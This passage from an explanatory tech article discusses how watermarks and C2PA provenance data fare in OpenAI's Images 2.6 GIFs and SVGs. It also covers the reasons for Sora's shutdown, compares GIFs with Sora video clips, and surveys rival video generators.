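This won't happen to every pixel. If the watermark raises another pixel from 123 to 125, the software rounds 123 to 118 and 125 to 130, so the difference grows from 2 to 12. Dithering can also preserve some of the pattern, because it keeps the average colour of an area close to the original. A watermark that covers the whole picture may therefore survive, but it seems more likely to be lost in a cartoon with large flat areas and a small colour table than in a photo.

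Having several frames could make the watermark easier to detect. If it is in all of them, the detector has up to sixteen chances to find it. These chances aren't independent, though, since the same loss of colour affects every frame.

Somebody could test this by making a hundred GIFs and running a SynthID detector on them before and after sending them through a few popular messaging apps.

### And in an SVG?

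An SVG can contain a C2PA record too, but it is stored as text alongside the shapes, so anyone with a text editor can delete it. If OpenAI had signed the SVG of Pip and the juice bar's owner changed "navy" to "green", the hash would no longer match. The checking software would report a change but couldn't distinguish an honest edit from an attempt to mislead.

SynthID for images almost certainly doesn't survive in an SVG, because an SVG made of shapes has no pixels to hold the pattern. Even if the ordinary picture that OpenAI's API converts has a watermark, the SVG will describe Pip's body as, say, an orange circle, without the tiny variations in colour that make up the watermark. Turning the SVG back into an ordinary picture won't restore them.

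## Is this a return to video after Sora?

OpenAI stopped offering Sora, its video generator, about six weeks before it released Images 2.6. Images 2.6 can make animated GIFs, but it can't do most of what Sora did.

### What was Sora, and when did it close?

Sora made video clips from written prompts. Its realistic scenes caused a stir when OpenAI previewed it in February 2024, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*. Ten months later OpenAI released an updated version, Sora Turbo, to mixed reviews. By then there were many competing video models.

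OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced the next version on September 30, 2025. Sora 2 produced sound as well as pictures, including dialogue that matched the speakers. It had its own app, which was partly a social network. The app reached the top of the Photo and Video category in Apple's App Store within a day, according to radio station 93.3 The Eagle's news report *OpenAi Shutting Down Sora Video Creation App* (2026).

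On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was "saying goodbye to Sora", but gave no dates. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* later set out a two-stage shutdown. The app and website closed on April 26, just under seven months after Sora 2 came out, and the API was due to close on September 24.

The later date gave companies five more months to replace Sora in their own products. *Sora API終了はいつ？* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide from August, explained how to save finished videos and choose another service. OpenAI urged people to export their clips as soon as possible because it planned to delete Sora data permanently. Customers could spend unused ChatGPT or Sora credits in Codex.

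### Why did OpenAI close it?

OpenAI cited focus and computing power as its reasons for shutting down Sora. A spokesperson said that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora researchers would continue to work on "world simulation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. World simulation means building models that predict how the physical world behaves, which OpenAI hopes will help robots do practical tasks.

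Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Under pressure from Anthropic and Google, OpenAI was putting its money and chips into products for businesses. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later described the closure as part of broader cuts to "side projects" that needed many servers.

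Sora was also losing money and users. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the loss at roughly $1 million a day. About a million people used Sora each day at its peak, but the number soon fell below 500,000. At that level, a loss of $1 million a day is more than $2 per daily user, or over $60 a month, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month.

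BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* mentions reports of a much higher figure, that OpenAI could be spending more than $15 million a day. Spending differs from losses, but if both figures described the same day, Sora would have had to earn about $14 million that day. That seems implausible for an app of its size, so the estimates probably cover different periods or use different methods. BGR also mentions speculation that OpenAI was tidying up its business before going public.

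Copyright holders also objected to Sora clips that used their work, and deepfake experts and people in the entertainment industry worried about the use of real people's likenesses. These disputes may have made Sora less attractive to keep, but there is little evidence that they caused the closure. OpenAI didn't give them as a reason, and it had a deal with Disney. Engadget reported that the deal was ending along with the app.

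Some critics also thought OpenAI had shut Sora down for business reasons. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* collected their reactions. One critic argued that in six months Sora had made it normal to be unsure whether a video was real, and that this uncertainty would outlast the app.

### How does a GIF compare with a Sora clip?

The length and size of a Sora clip depended on the user's plan. People with an invitation could make about five free 10-second videos a day, while the most expensive plan allowed 25 seconds. The table uses the default GIF settings from OpenAI's API and, for Sora, a typical film speed of 24 frames a second:

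| | Images 2.6 GIF | Sora 2 clip |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.8 seconds by default | Up to 10 seconds (free), 15 (Plus) or 25 (Pro) |
| Frames | 9 by default, 16 at most | 240 in 10 seconds |
| Frames per second | 5 by default | 24 (assumed) |
| Picture size | Varies, for example 512 × 512 pixels | 1280 × 720 (Plus) or 1920 × 1080 (Pro) |
| Sound | None | Dialogue and sound effects |

Suppose a dog's jump for a frisbee takes 0.6 seconds. A film-speed clip shows it in about 14 frames, so the viewer sees the dog crouch, leave the ground, twist and land. A GIF at the default speed shows it in three. That may be enough for a joke, but the dog will seem to skip from one pose to the next.

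A GIF is easier to correct by hand than a video. If the frisbee is the wrong colour, the user has at most sixteen frames to fix. In a 10-second video, the frisbee might be visible in 100 frames, and the new colour would have to follow it as it spins and passes through shadow. Doing that one frame at a time would be tedious, so video editors use software that tracks an object through the clip.

For some uses, the biggest difference is that GIFs have no sound. A café could use a GIF to show steam rising from a cup, but it would need video to have a barista tell viewers about a new drink.

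### Do 20 times as many frames cost 20 times as much?

A 10-second video at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, 20 times as many as a 12-frame GIF. The video's frames may also be larger. At 1280 by 720 pixels each, they contain about 221 million pixels, about 70 times the 3.1 million in a GIF with 12 frames of 512 by 512.

But neither number measures the difference in computation, because video models usually don't process every pixel of every frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly the same. If a dog runs past a fence, the fence hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so the model can represent it once for several frames. Many video models therefore work with a compressed version of the clip, in which each block of numbers covers a small area of the picture over several frames. Another part of the system then expands the blocks into full frames.

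Suppose the frames in the GIF and the clip are the same size, and the video model packs every four frames into one set of blocks. The 240 frames become 60 sets. If the image model needs one set for each of its twelve frames, the video needs only five times as many:

(240 ÷ 4) ÷ 12 = 5

The clip could still take more than five times as much computation as the GIF. Many of these models compare each block with every other block, so that the dog at the end of the clip matches the dog at the beginning. Five times as many blocks means 25 times as many pairs to compare. The clip would therefore take between five and 25 times as much computation as the GIF, depending on how much of the model's computation goes into these comparisons. Larger video frames would raise the ratio.

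The two models may also differ in size, or in how many passes they need to finish a picture. A short GIF almost certainly needs much less computing than a 10-second Sora clip, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about Images 2.6 to work out the ratio, so "20 times less" would be a guess.

### The case for a return to motion

OpenAI itself comes closest to presenting GIFs as a return to video, saying in its launch post that people can use them to "bring motion to your images", though its examples are mascots and product shots rather than films.

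The GIFs also suit some of what people used Sora for. The Information recalled Sora partly for its memes of Sam Altman. A meme has to be quick to make and easy to share, and it rarely needs to be 25 seconds long. Oberoi compared the new GIFs to a moving version of Bitmoji, the cartoon versions of themselves that people send in chats. Someone who used Sora to make a friend's cat dance may be just as happy with a GIF.

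GIFs could help with film-making. A director planning a chase could make a GIF of each shot to show where the actors run and which way the camera turns. Together the GIFs would make a rough moving storyboard, so jerky movement and the lack of sound wouldn't matter.

More people can use the GIFs, too. According to *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026), a guide on the technology site Gizmodo, free access to the Sora 2 app was by invitation, and British users missed out. OpenAI is offering Images 2.6 worldwide and on every plan.

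### The case against

The launch summary on gen-ai.news states the opposite view most clearly. It places the GIFs near "lightweight motion graphics" but short of full video generation, and calls the whole release incremental. The site's summary of The Decoder's report similarly describes the results as "flipbook-style" animation. Oberoi's article on the new feature doesn't mention Sora.

The technical differences support this view. The GIFs come from an image model, last a second or two at normal settings and have no sound, so nobody could use them for a conversation between two characters or a continuous shot of someone walking through a house.

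OpenAI also had a larger purpose for Sora. It said in 2025 that training on large amounts of video would help AI models understand the physical world. To make a convincing clip of a basketball shot, for example, a model has to get the bounce off the backboard right. A nine-frame GIF can show the ball in the player's hands, in the air and in the net without showing the bounce. So even very good GIFs would be weak evidence of progress toward models that understand the physical world.

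The GIFs are probably not a return to video, if that means OpenAI is making a video generator again. They are better understood as a cheaper way to meet some of the same demand. They fit the reasons OpenAI gave for closing Sora, because they use far fewer frames and are part of ChatGPT rather than a separate app that OpenAI has to run.

### Has OpenAI done anything else with video?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have released another video generator since it closed Sora, but it has reportedly discussed letting another company bring Sora back.

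The other company is a start-up for film-makers. Its founders include Jeffrey Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, and Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI. In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that they planned to train their own video models and were talking to investors.

In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up about Sora. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, explains that the start-up would adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service for film professionals. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up.

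The two sides hadn't decided whether the start-up would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, it could run Sora on its own computers and change it extensively. AI companies usually guard their weights closely, but Peebles already knows how Sora works and how OpenAI trained it, so sharing the weights with his company would be less risky than sharing them with strangers. Neither company had commented publicly by October 13.

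Even if the deal goes ahead, it won't necessarily put video back in ChatGPT. The start-up would sell to film-makers, and OpenAI would have a stake in the business without having to supply free clips to the public.

OpenAI's launch page for Sora 2 now directs visitors to image creation in ChatGPT. This shows that OpenAI would like former Sora users to go there, but the link may predate the GIFs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI designed them as a replacement.

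### What do rivals offer?

People who want real video still have several options. The Information noted that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pressed ahead with video while OpenAI withdrew. AIUU's guide suggested replacing Sora with Google's Veo, Kling from the Chinese company Kuaishou, or Seedance from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and advised customers to compare prices and how they would get access. Gray's October guide also pointed readers in Britain to video tools that still worked there.

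These tools can also be used to make GIFs. Suppose someone has a video of a cat waving and wants a GIF of the best two seconds. At 24 frames a second, that part has 48 frames. Keeping every fourth frame leaves 12, which ordinary conversion software can save as a GIF with a delay of 0.17 seconds per frame, so it plays at almost exactly the original speed.

The cat's movement may look more natural this way, because the frames come from one continuous action, but its paw could jump when the loop restarts. Some video generators let the user supply the first and last frames, and using the same picture for both prevents the jump. Making the GIF from a video takes more work than asking ChatGPT for one, and the video model has to generate four times as many frames as the GIF will use.
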